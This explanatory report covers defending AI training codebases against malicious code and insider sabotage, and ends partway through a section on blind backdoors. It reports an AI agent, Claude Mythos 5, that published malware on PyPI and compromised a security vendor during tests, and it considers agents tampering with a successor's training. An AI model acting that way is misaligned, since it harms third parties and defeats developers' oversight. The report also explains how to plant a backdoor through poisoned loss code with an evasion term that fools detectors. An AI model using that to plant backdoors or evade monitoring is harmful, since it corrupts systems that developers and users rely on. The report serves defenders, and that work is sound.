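# Protecting an AI System and Its Developer's Codebase from Malicious Code and Insider Sabotage

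## What it means to sabotage an AI system through its code

Sabotaging an AI system through its code means deliberately changing the software that builds, trains or runs the system so that it works badly or serves somebody other than its owner. The saboteur may be a stranger, a supplier, an employee or, where developers let AI models write code, one of those models. Most of the defences come from decades of practice in ordinary software security. AI systems are harder to check than ordinary software because the finished product is an enormous file of numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program, so a fault introduced early can be very hard to find later.

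The simplest example is a training script, the program that feeds data to a model and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose someone changes one line so that some of the adjustments are slightly wrong. The script still runs, and the loss, a measure of the model's error that engineers monitor, still goes down. Weeks later the model scores somewhat below expectations, and the team has many innocent explanations to check before anyone rereads that line.

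Something close to this has happened by accident. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a one-line error in TRL, a training library from the company Hugging Face. The code should have applied a separate correction to each token (a word or piece of a word), but it used an average over the whole sequence instead. The loss kept falling even though the gradients, which determine how the weights are adjusted, were wrong.

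Engineers often find faults like this when they look for them. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software against trusted references. Across three training frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, meaning the run continued without an error message. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed their convergence checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end. In one case, the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of a set of matrices throughout the model. The matrices were square, so no size check caught the mistake. The loss started at 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives, but it still fell. In another case, a training step failed to change 92% of the sampled weights that it should have changed.

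All of these were honest mistakes. They are evidence that a harmful change could go unnoticed, but not that anyone has deliberately hidden one. Wen and colleagues were also testing newly released models, whose supporting code is new, so their count probably overstates the problem for a mature codebase. Mature code still has silent bugs, though. *TTrace* (2025) reports three previously unknown ones in NVIDIA's widely used training software, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. Faulty hardware can produce the same symptoms. In the experiments in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), one defective machine consistently disturbed the gradients while its loss curve matched that of a healthy machine. A developer who discovers that a run went wrong therefore still has to work out whether someone caused it deliberately.

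### Where a hostile program can enter

A large model passes through a long chain of software before anyone uses it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured a stack of 48 open-source projects of the kind that companies run in production. Those projects directly name 4,664 dependencies, meaning outside software that a project installs and runs as part of its own. Tracing the dependencies of those dependencies all the way down leads to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. No developer runs exactly this stack, but it shows the rough scale of the code involved, which is more than any team could read.

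An AI system begins with source code, the instructions that the developer's engineers write to prepare data, train the model and test it. Anyone with permission to edit that code, or with a stolen account that has it, can add malicious instructions. Insider sabotage is a realistic concern, since ByteDance accused an intern of interfering with its training jobs in 2024.

Dependencies change constantly. The slides of Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) mention 46 rounds of merging updates from an outside training framework in seven weeks. Each round could also bring in malicious code from a stranger. The Argonne team runs 50 training steps after every merge and accepts the update only if the loss, the size of the gradients and the peak memory use match the earlier version exactly. This is a good test for changes in the arithmetic, but it would miss a payload (the part of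 a malicious program that does the harm) that waited until step 51 or merely copied passwords.

An attacker can sabotage an AI system through its training data without access to the developer's systems. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code collections that were later used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, after which users could get around the model's safety guardrails. Developers run filters to remove such material, but the filters are themselves programs that an attacker could replace or weaken.

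During the training run, many machines execute the code together, often for weeks. Each machine runs the code from a container image, which bundles the program with the system libraries it needs. Someone who alters that image, or the run's settings, can change the training without touching the source code that engineers review.

The training run periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and settings, which people can understand by reading, from trained artifacts, such as checkpoints, which they cannot. An attacker could train a tampered model elsewhere and replace the real checkpoint with it. The file itself may also be dangerous, because some formats run code when a program opens them. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face's public site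 that would run an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

Developers release software through a build pipeline, the automated steps that test, assemble, sign and publish it. The pipeline holds credentials for many other systems, so attackers can gain a lot by compromising it. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the pipeline of LiteLLM, an AI software package, to publish a version that stole its users' cloud credentials.

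The last stage in the chain is the agent, a model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and connect to other services. A malicious tool can carry hidden instructions for the agent as well as hidden code, and can then use the agent's permissions. When the agent works on the developer's own source code, an attack through the tool can reach the code at the start of the chain.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this route than for others. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, rates each technique, in ascending order, as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Its July 2026 version rates compromise through AI software, data, models and agent tools as realized, tampering with the registries that store container images as demonstrated, and tampering with the hardware supply as only feasible. These ratings apply to techniques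 in general, so a high rating does not imply that anyone has used the technique to ruin a large training run.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Security engineers usually sort threats by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. Availability means that a system works when people need it. Integrity, which matters most here, means that nobody has changed code, data or models without authorisation. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use the phrase "secret or unauthorized modifications". The word "secret" is useful because it covers sabotage by people who are allowed to make changes. An engineer may have every right to edit a training script, and an executive may have the right to approve almost anything, but neither has the right to hide a harmful function from the rest of the organisation.

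Within attacks on integrity, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own, or wasteful to run, from model subversion, which aims to keep the model working but make it serve the attacker. The crudest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which an evaluator can expose by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only when a chosen condition is met. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only when it recognises a government project. The hardest to find would be a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to serve one party's interests without disclosing it, with no trigger for a tester to find. Banerjee and Aarne think that models at the time of writing lacked the abilities a secret loyalty needs, but may soon acquire them.

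They also consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, since a damaged model does worse on benchmarks. That seems right when an attack damages a good model late in training, because the developer can compare it with earlier checkpoints. It is less convincing when the training code was wrong from the start. To notice that a model is 5% worse than it should be, someone has to know how good it should be, and there is usually no correctly trained version to compare it with. Engineers found the silent faults in *Plumbline* mostly by checking individual parts of the training against an independent reference.

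Banerjee and Aarne think it quite plausible that an attacker would plant bugs or inefficiencies in the training infrastructure to slow a developer down, but they leave this kind of attack out of their analysis. It is central to protecting a codebase, so sabotage has to include deliberate damage to the development work as well as to the model. An attacker can use the same access for both. Code poisoning, which means changing training code so that it produces a worse or a backdoored model, can cause either kind of damage, depending on what the attacker writes. An attacker might also combine the two by degrading a data filter and then sending poisoned examples through it.

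Theft of model weights is a different problem from sabotage because it breaches confidentiality and leaves the developer's own model working correctly. A thief needs read access and a way to move a very large file out, whereas a saboteur needs write access and may need to change only one line. Defences against theft, such as limits on outgoing data, therefore do little to stop a malicious edit. The two problems still overlap, since one stolen password may give both kinds of access, and an attacker who has read the data filters can design examples that pass them.

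### The basic tools of defence

Most protective measures combine a few simple tools. One is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash.

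An outsider can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source and confirming that the result is identical. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this fails for trained models. Tiny differences in rounding and in the order in which the chips finish their work accumulate, so two runs of the same procedure end with different weights. A checkpoint's hash identifies the file but not the process that produced it. Argonne's exact match over 50 steps suggests that short stretches of training can be repeated exactly, but 50 steps is far short of an entire run.

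A digital signature ties a file to a person or an organisation. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't guarantee that the file is safe, because if attackers control the build pipeline, it will sign their version too.

Developers keep source code in a code repository, which records every change and the account that made it. In code review, a second person reads a change before it takes effect. Reviewers can miss malicious code that looks ordinary. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how attackers broke into the network equipment maker Juniper and wrote a secret password into its product's code. The password went unnoticed for two years because it resembled the debugging code that programmers leave in their programs.

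A package registry is a public collection of software from which computers download dependencies automatically. The main registry for Python, the usual language for machine learning, is PyPI. Attackers there have long relied on typosquatting, which means publishing a malicious package under a name easily confused with that of a popular one. Lohn counts at least 40 instances between 2017 and 2020, including one package with over half a million downloads.

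An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Anyone with a copy can usually do whatever its owner could, which for a developer may include overwriting models or publishing packages. This is why so many payloads begin by searching a machine for tokens.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine or the network, so that any damage stays inside. Flaws in this isolation can let the damage spread, and a program that behaves well during an hour in a sandbox may behave differently later.

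### Systems that help to make themselves

These tools were designed for software that people write and machines run, but a self-modifying system does some of the writing itself. The term covers an AI system that changes its own code, memory or weights, as well as one that does much of the work of building its successor. Examples range from a single agent that rewrites its own scripts between tasks to a laboratory's current model that writes most of the code for the next one, with engineers approving the changes. In both cases, the system's output becomes part of its later versions, so a payload can pass from version to version without the attacker coming back. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler could pass a hidden function on to later copies of itself in much the same way.

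A rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt more than training code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists other targets, including artificial training text, the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, and the AI systems that grade a new model's answers. The corruption would be easier to see in some targets than in others. Engineers can compare an agent's edited script with the previous version line by line, but they can't read a change that reaches the next model through its weights in the same way.

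The idea that someone might sabotage AI software before its release predates today's language models. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning that the system modifies itself). Its category of deliberate harm before deployment includes sabotage by anyone with the necessary access, "a programmer, tester, even janitor", as well as by hackers who alter source code and people who supply unsafe training data. The paper reports no experiments and contains little on defence, and Yampolskiy noted that many problems fit more than one category. Sabotage at a laboratory whose model writes its successor's code could fit two, because an employee plants a malicious line on purpose and the system then carries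 it forward independently.

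## Decide which attackers to defend against

A developer has to decide which attackers to plan for before choosing defences, because a measure that keeps strangers out may not stop an employee who is already allowed to edit the training code. Banerjee and Aarne profile four groups: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. The table below adds criminals and splits insiders into three kinds, because an angry engineer, a spy and a chief executive call for different defences.

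| Attacker | Starting access | Skill | Motive | What deters them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals after credentials | None; they get in through stolen passwords or malicious packages | Varies widely | Money | Poor returns compared with other crimes |
| Aggrieved employees | Permission to change code, data or training jobs | Close knowledge of the systems and of gaps in monitoring | Grievance or ideology | Prosecution and civil claims |
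| Recruited insiders | The same, with a foreign service behind them | The same, plus outside expertise | Ideology, money or pressure | Espionage charges |
| Executives | Authority to override controls | May need engineers to do the work | Power or personal gain | Little inside the company |
| States | Network intrusion, suppliers, recruited staff | Very high | Military or economic advantage | Exposure, sanctions, retaliation |
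| Terrorist groups | Mostly public training data | Low to moderate | A political cause | Prosecution or military retaliation |
| AI agents acting outside their authorisation | Whatever permissions the developer gave them | Depends on the model | Unintended goals, or a task pursued too far | Possibly retraining or shutdown |

### Which attackers are most likely

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of an AI system. States have strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations, such as the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. But the risk of exposure holds them back. Even a rich state also has a limited stock of zero-days (flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about) and may not want to use one on a minor target.

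Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. The penalties are severe, but an employee who decides to act has a good chance of success. The legal deterrent is also less certain for an employee acting alone. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but prosecutors would probably charge a lone employee under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested that law on someone who corrupted a model using access the employer had granted.

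Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives more than the word "insider" might suggest. A senior leader can often override a security control, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would review it. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since its cars carried software that detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them, much as a backdoored model might. Junior engineers have less authority but more direct access to the training code, and their actions attract less attention.

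They consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try but less likely than a state to succeed, because such groups would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. How well that works is uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne describe Pliny the Liberator's effect on DeepSeek R1 as a deliberate attack by one person. In a separate post, Banerjee says that xAI's Grok 4 had trained on social media posts full of Pliny's tricks for defeating guardrails, so a short phrase was enough to switch its guardrails off. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public code. The Grok case suggests that public text can create a working backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about whether an outsider could do it on purpose.

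Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main candidates because corrupting a model pays badly compared with ransomware or selling stolen weights. A criminal could bias a model that traders rely on and then bet on the result, but too many steps could fail. This argument is convincing for criminals who set out to corrupt a model, but less convincing for the codebase, where a thief who only wants passwords may end up with permission to change training code. The criminal package campaigns of 2026 were after such credentials. States use the same route. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon linked a North Korean group to attacks on open-source software. A developer who discovers that an access token was stolen therefore can't assume that the thief only wanted money.

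Banerjee and Aarne worry that an AI agent could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals, though they think current models probably can't do this yet. Agents have already done less ambitious harm. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published malware on PyPI and compromised a security vendor during cybersecurity tests. According to Gooding's *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (2026), the company blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

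All of these ratings are two researchers' qualitative judgements, and they concern attacks on models rather than on development work. A developer with a limited budget probably shouldn't start with the attackers at the top of the ranking, because defences against a determined state are the most expensive and the least certain. A rule that a second person must approve each change to the training code hinders a criminal with a stolen account, an angry employee and an AI agent. It also makes sabotage harder for a state, which would have to recruit two people or deceive one. Executives can waive the rule, so somebody outside their authority has to be able to see when they do.

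### Whether states would sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting state sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later restated the argument and answered its critics.

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A state that alone had it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. The most plausible route to such a lead is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. This could make a lead of a few months impossible to close.

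Rivals would therefore want to stop the project early, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Rivals' options range from covertly degrading training runs to physically destroying the equipment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat of sabotage would deter states from bidding for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default, and lists model poisoning among the possible forms of sabotage.

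Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticize the comparison with nuclear weapons because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so these projections can't settle the point.

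Credibility is a harder problem for them. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of war. They also doubt that sabotage would work for long, since the victim could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each side would watch the other so nervously that a misreading could start a war. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, in which case no single moment would offer one side total dominance.

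Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of misreading a rival comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also say that MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible. The second argument addresses the complaint that sabotage is hard to trace, but it doesn't show that the sabotage would succeed or that the victim would not escalate.

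Most of this dispute is about whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace. A developer has the narrower question of whether a state might quietly interfere with its training runs, and covert interference doesn't require a credible public threat or a stable balance. Even if Wildeford and Delaney are right about deterrence, a laboratory could still have an intruder in its systems.

The argument also implies that securing a codebase could be destabilizing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise against hardening a project in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends the opposite, including dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing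 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Even if the warning is right, it is a poor reason to leave training code unprotected, because criminals and employees could also exploit any weakness left open for the sake of stability.

Nobody has publicly documented a case of a state sabotaging another country's AI project. The known precedents involve other technologies. Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing normal readings to their operators. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. The malware fast16 corrupted engineering calculations. Banerjee suggests that successful sabotage may stay secret, since neither the victim nor the attacker has much reason to publicise it. That is plausible,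 but it isn't evidence that such sabotage has happened.

Russia's Pravda network is the nearest thing to a state campaign against AI models. Its roughly 150 websites have published millions of articles in a form suited to the programs that collect training data. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed how any model behaves. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few that referred to Pravda sites were nearly all on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers thought the lack of better sources explained these references better than tampering with training data did.

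Banerjee and Aarne consider state sabotage unlikely at current levels of AI capability, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China and do not think AI is essential to weapons development yet. Their ranking of states as the most likely attacker only compares states with other attackers, so it is consistent with a low overall risk. Both conditions could change faster than a developer could rebuild its security.

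### What RAND's security levels would do against tampering

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for describing how well a laboratory protects itself. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should withstand. The report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights and explicitly excludes integrity, so the last column of the table is an inference from the purpose of each level.

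| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Likely effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Stops casual vandalism of an exposed system |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Stops many stolen-password attacks, but not a malicious package that the developer installs itself |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, but not necessarily the number who can edit training code |
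| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Makes intrusion much harder, but approved code still enters the protected area |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Could stop nearly all outsiders, but doesn't show that the code inside is correct |

The third level has the largest gap. Few people need to read a model's full weights, so RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use a model but not copy it. A laboratory could adopt these interfaces, meet every other requirement for stopping insider theft, and still let one person change the training code without review.

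The levels are also less precise than their numbering suggests. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. RAND asked experts how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, then averaged and rounded their answers. Most of the 32 people it interviewed commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some disagreed considerably.

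Later work has begun to include integrity, mostly at the highest security levels. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national programme to reach level five and aims to prevent malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a level-five design that protects both the secrecy and the integrity of weights with strict partitions, one-way data links and fixed software. The design is for facilities that run finished models. A developer could not protect training code by freezing it, because that code changes every day.

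*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns level five into a first version of a working standard for AI data centres. The related task force has more than 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers and chip providers, and its goals cover insiders and suppliers as well as hackers (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the original approach to research ideas, with five levels of its own, but like the original it aims to prevent disclosure. Banerjee's complaint that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework still seems fair for the lower levels, where most developers would have to start.

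### What laboratories promise and what the law requires

AI laboratories' policies have followed RAND in focusing on theft. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, promised to strongly protect the weights of the company's more capable models against criminal groups, terrorists and ordinary insiders. The promise did not cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year tied its recommendations to RAND's security levels, reaching level four for models that could automate AI research.

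The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must list the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code doesn't name state attackers, and leaves each company to decide which others it expects. This part of the code mentions only the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so a company could meet the wording while giving little thought to an authorised employee who makes a harmful change.

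California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of protection, and the clause covers weights, not the code that produces them. Developers must report unauthorised modification of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that found a saboteur before release would not have to report the incident under that provision.

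## Work out what malicious code can do to a training run

Someone who can change the training code can crash the run, slow it down, weaken the model or give it a backdoor. Engineers monitor a run mainly by its throughput (how much data it processes per second), its loss curve and the model's benchmark scores. The table shows how each kind of damage would probably affect these measurements, and which accidental fault would look similar.

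| Damage | Throughput | Loss curve | Benchmarks | Innocent fault that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed run | Drops to zero | Stops, then resumes from a checkpoint | Unchanged once the run finishes | A failed machine or a shortage of memory |
| Slower run | Lower, perhaps from the first step | Normal for each step, but late by the calendar | Unchanged, unless a deadline cuts the run short | Work divided unevenly between machines |
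| Weaker model | Usually normal | Slightly high, or normal | Lower | Wrong gradients or a poor choice of training method |
| Backdoored model | Slightly lower if the code does extra work | Almost normal | Almost unchanged | A misleading shortcut that the model learned from its data |

A crash is probably the least useful of these to a saboteur, because everybody notices it and engineers can restart from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since then. Engineers can learn little about the cause from one crash. If the run crashes at the same step on other machines, the fault is probably in the code or the data, though it may still be an honest mistake. A payload that also corrupted the checkpoints would do more harm, since the team would have to restart from an older one after each crash.

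### What a hidden slowdown would cost

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training, for 90 days at $2 an hour each. The run costs $20,000 an hour and $43.2 million in total. A payload then slows every step slightly, reducing throughput by 5%. The run now needs about 94.7 days (90 ÷ 0.95) to process the same data, which adds almost five days and about $2.3 million. If the saboteur caused crashes instead, and each lost three hours, it would take about 38 of them to waste as much money, and somebody would surely investigate before then.

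Ordinary inefficiency could easily hide a loss of this size. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 training jobs that ByteDance ran between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 accelerators. The accelerators have to exchange results at every step, so one slow worker, or straggler, holds up all the others. Lin and colleagues recorded how long operations took and simulated how fast each job would have run if comparable operations had all taken the same time. They found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than this ideal. In the worst cases, stragglers wasted 45% of a job's resources.

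A steady slowdown wouldn't look suspicious either. In the affected jobs, most steps were slow by a similar amount, and faulty servers were rarely the cause. More often, engineers had divided the model's layers unevenly between machines, a batch mixed long and short texts, or the programs kept pausing to clear unused memory. A saboteur could probably cause any of these with a small edit that a reviewer would mistake for poor tuning.

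If throughput drops by 5% in the middle of a run, the drop should be visible on a graph, and the team can look at what changed that day. But if the payload slows the run from the first step, the team has no healthy period to compare with. ByteDance's method might miss it too, because its simulation compares operations with each other. If every accelerator were 5% slower, the simulated ideal would also be 5% slower.

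A better check is to run a short job with trusted code on the same machines before the main run. This works only if repeated runs of the short job differ by much less than 5%. The ByteDance figures don't show whether they do, because they measure the distance from an ideal, not the variation between identical runs.

Five days out of ninety is a modest delay for an attacker who wants to hold back a rival, and a larger slowdown would be easier to notice. The attacker could do more damage by letting the run finish on time with a bad result.

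### Weakening the model

The loss curve may give little warning that a model is getting worse. Clark describes an accidental example in *Import AI 457*, a newsletter about AI research. Researchers at Tilde Research studied Muon, an optimizer, which is the part of the training software that uses gradients to update the weights. They found that Muon could permanently disable many of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers. By step 500, more than a quarter of the neurons were effectively dead.

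Tilde then trained two models with 1.1 billion weights, one using Muon and the other using its own optimizer, Aurora. The Muon model's final loss was 2.31 and the Aurora model's was 2.26, a difference of about 2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Aurora model scored 10 points higher. Tilde was promoting its own product, and the gap may be smaller on other tests. Still, the flaw was in an optimizer that people had chosen because they thought it was good, so a saboteur who did similar damage could defend the change as a reasonable technical decision.

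### fast16, a program built to falsify results

The best documented program for falsifying computation attacked weapons research, not AI. *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, was the first public analysis of this Windows program, whose parts date from 2005. One part carried the payload, a driver, from computer to computer. The driver was a low-level component that started with the machine and sat between the disk and everything that read from it.

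When the computer loaded a program, the driver compared the instructions with 101 patterns and replaced those that matched. It made the changes only in memory and left the manufacturer's file on the disk untouched, so checking the file's hash on a clean machine would not have revealed the changes. Most of the replacements only redirected the program, but one block of code rescaled the numbers in three internal arrays.

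To find the targets, SentinelLABS searched a collection of software from the period for the same patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers use for work such as crash tests, structural analysis and environmental modelling. Symantec's *Fast16*, a later analysis, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, which simulates explosions. The pattern matches are the only evidence that PKPM and MOHID were targets.

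Symantec also identified what triggered the tampering. In the main routines for both programs, fast16 first checked that the simulation involved high explosives, then waited until one of the simulation's values had reached five times its starting level. It began to falsify the output only when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec notes that it reaches 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion device. An engineer who tested the infected software by simulating a car crash would have got correct results.

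fast16 falsified results only slightly at first. In LS-DYNA, it reduced the calculated stress linearly as density increased, at a rate that would bring it to 1% of the true value at a density of 60. At 33, the density in Symantec's test, the calculated stress would be about 90% of the true value. In AUTODYN, the linear reduction led to between 8% and 42% of the true value, depending on the version. A cruder routine cut its output to 10% as soon as an input fell between 30 and 65.

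Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis of the arithmetic, found the same general shape: true values at first, then a sloping line, then a constant. After setting the line, the routine never adjusted it to the simulation again, so the results followed an invented curve. Reversemode guessed that the target was the strength of some material, but published before Symantec identified the density condition.

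An engineer who doubted a result could have exposed the tampering by repeating the calculation on a second computer and getting a different answer. To prevent this, the program copied itself to other machines at the site through shared folders, relying on weak or default administrator passwords, so that the second computer would give the same wrong answer. It stayed inside the local network and wouldn't spread from a machine where it found any of 18 listed security products.

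The same problem would arise in a training cluster even if the malware didn't spread, because the machines normally run copies of one container image. Comparing machines is a good way to find a defective chip, but it can't reveal a payload that they all share. To detect that, a developer needs to compare them with a machine that runs separately obtained software on a network the attacker hasn't reached. Clark suggests that a superintelligence might use something like fast16 to prevent rival AI systems from being created. That is speculation, but a human attacker could use the same idea much sooner.

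It isn't clear how well fast16 worked. Symantec points out that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the program changed single outputs and left related values alone. fast16's rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers kept up with their victims' updates over several years. One group for an older version seems to come after a group for a newer one. Symantec wonders whether the users had seen strange results and gone back to the old version, though this assumes that the attackers added the groups in order. If they did, the victims may have noticed a problem without identifying its cause.

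SentinelLABS and Symantec established what the fast16 code does by reverse-engineering it, but who wrote it is an inference. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency, including a list of instructions for its operators on what to do if they found somebody else's hidden software. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS also found markers in the code from an old style of Unix programming that it associates with government or military work.

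SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the United States may have developed fast16. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says it was used against Iran. The leaked entry suggests that the agency knew about fast16 and wanted its operators to leave it alone, but that would also make sense if an ally had written the program. Symantec names no author, and neither company identifies a victim.

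### Code poisoning and the blind backdoor

A backdoor is harder to detect from performance metrics than a weakened model, because the backdoored model still performs well on ordinary tasks. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, but *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can also do it without poisoning the data, by changing the code that calculates the loss.

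The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. The attacker knows roughly what the model is for, what kind of data it will learn from and which designs are likely. The malicious code can read the model and each batch, but it can't change the weights directly. The rest of the codebase, including the optimizer, stays the same. The attacker can't adjust the code once it is in place, so it has to work the first time.

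Normally, the loss code measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. The poisoned code does this too, but it also makes altered copies of the examples, adds a trigger to each and gives them the labels that the attacker wants. It then returns a combined loss:

loss = α₀ × (main-task loss) + α₁ × (backdoor loss) + α₂ × (evasion loss)

The optional evasion loss trains the model to look normal to tools that search for backdoors. The rest of the training software minimizes whatever loss it receives, so it teaches the model both the intended task and the backdoor. The training data on disk stay clean.

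The difficulty is choosing the coefficients, the α values. If the backdoor's coefficient is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model's ordinary accuracy falls. The right balance depends on data and a model that the attacker has never seen. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code work out the balance during training, with an existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. Each loss has its own gradient, written g. The algorithm picks coefficients that are never negative, add up to 1 and make this quantity as small as possible:

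‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖²

The method finds the weighted average of the gradients that has the shortest length. A small step in the opposite direction reduces all the losses at once, unless no step can. The weighting also keeps one task from dominating the update. For example, if two gradients are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other, the longer one gets a coefficient of 1/5 and the shorter one 4/5.

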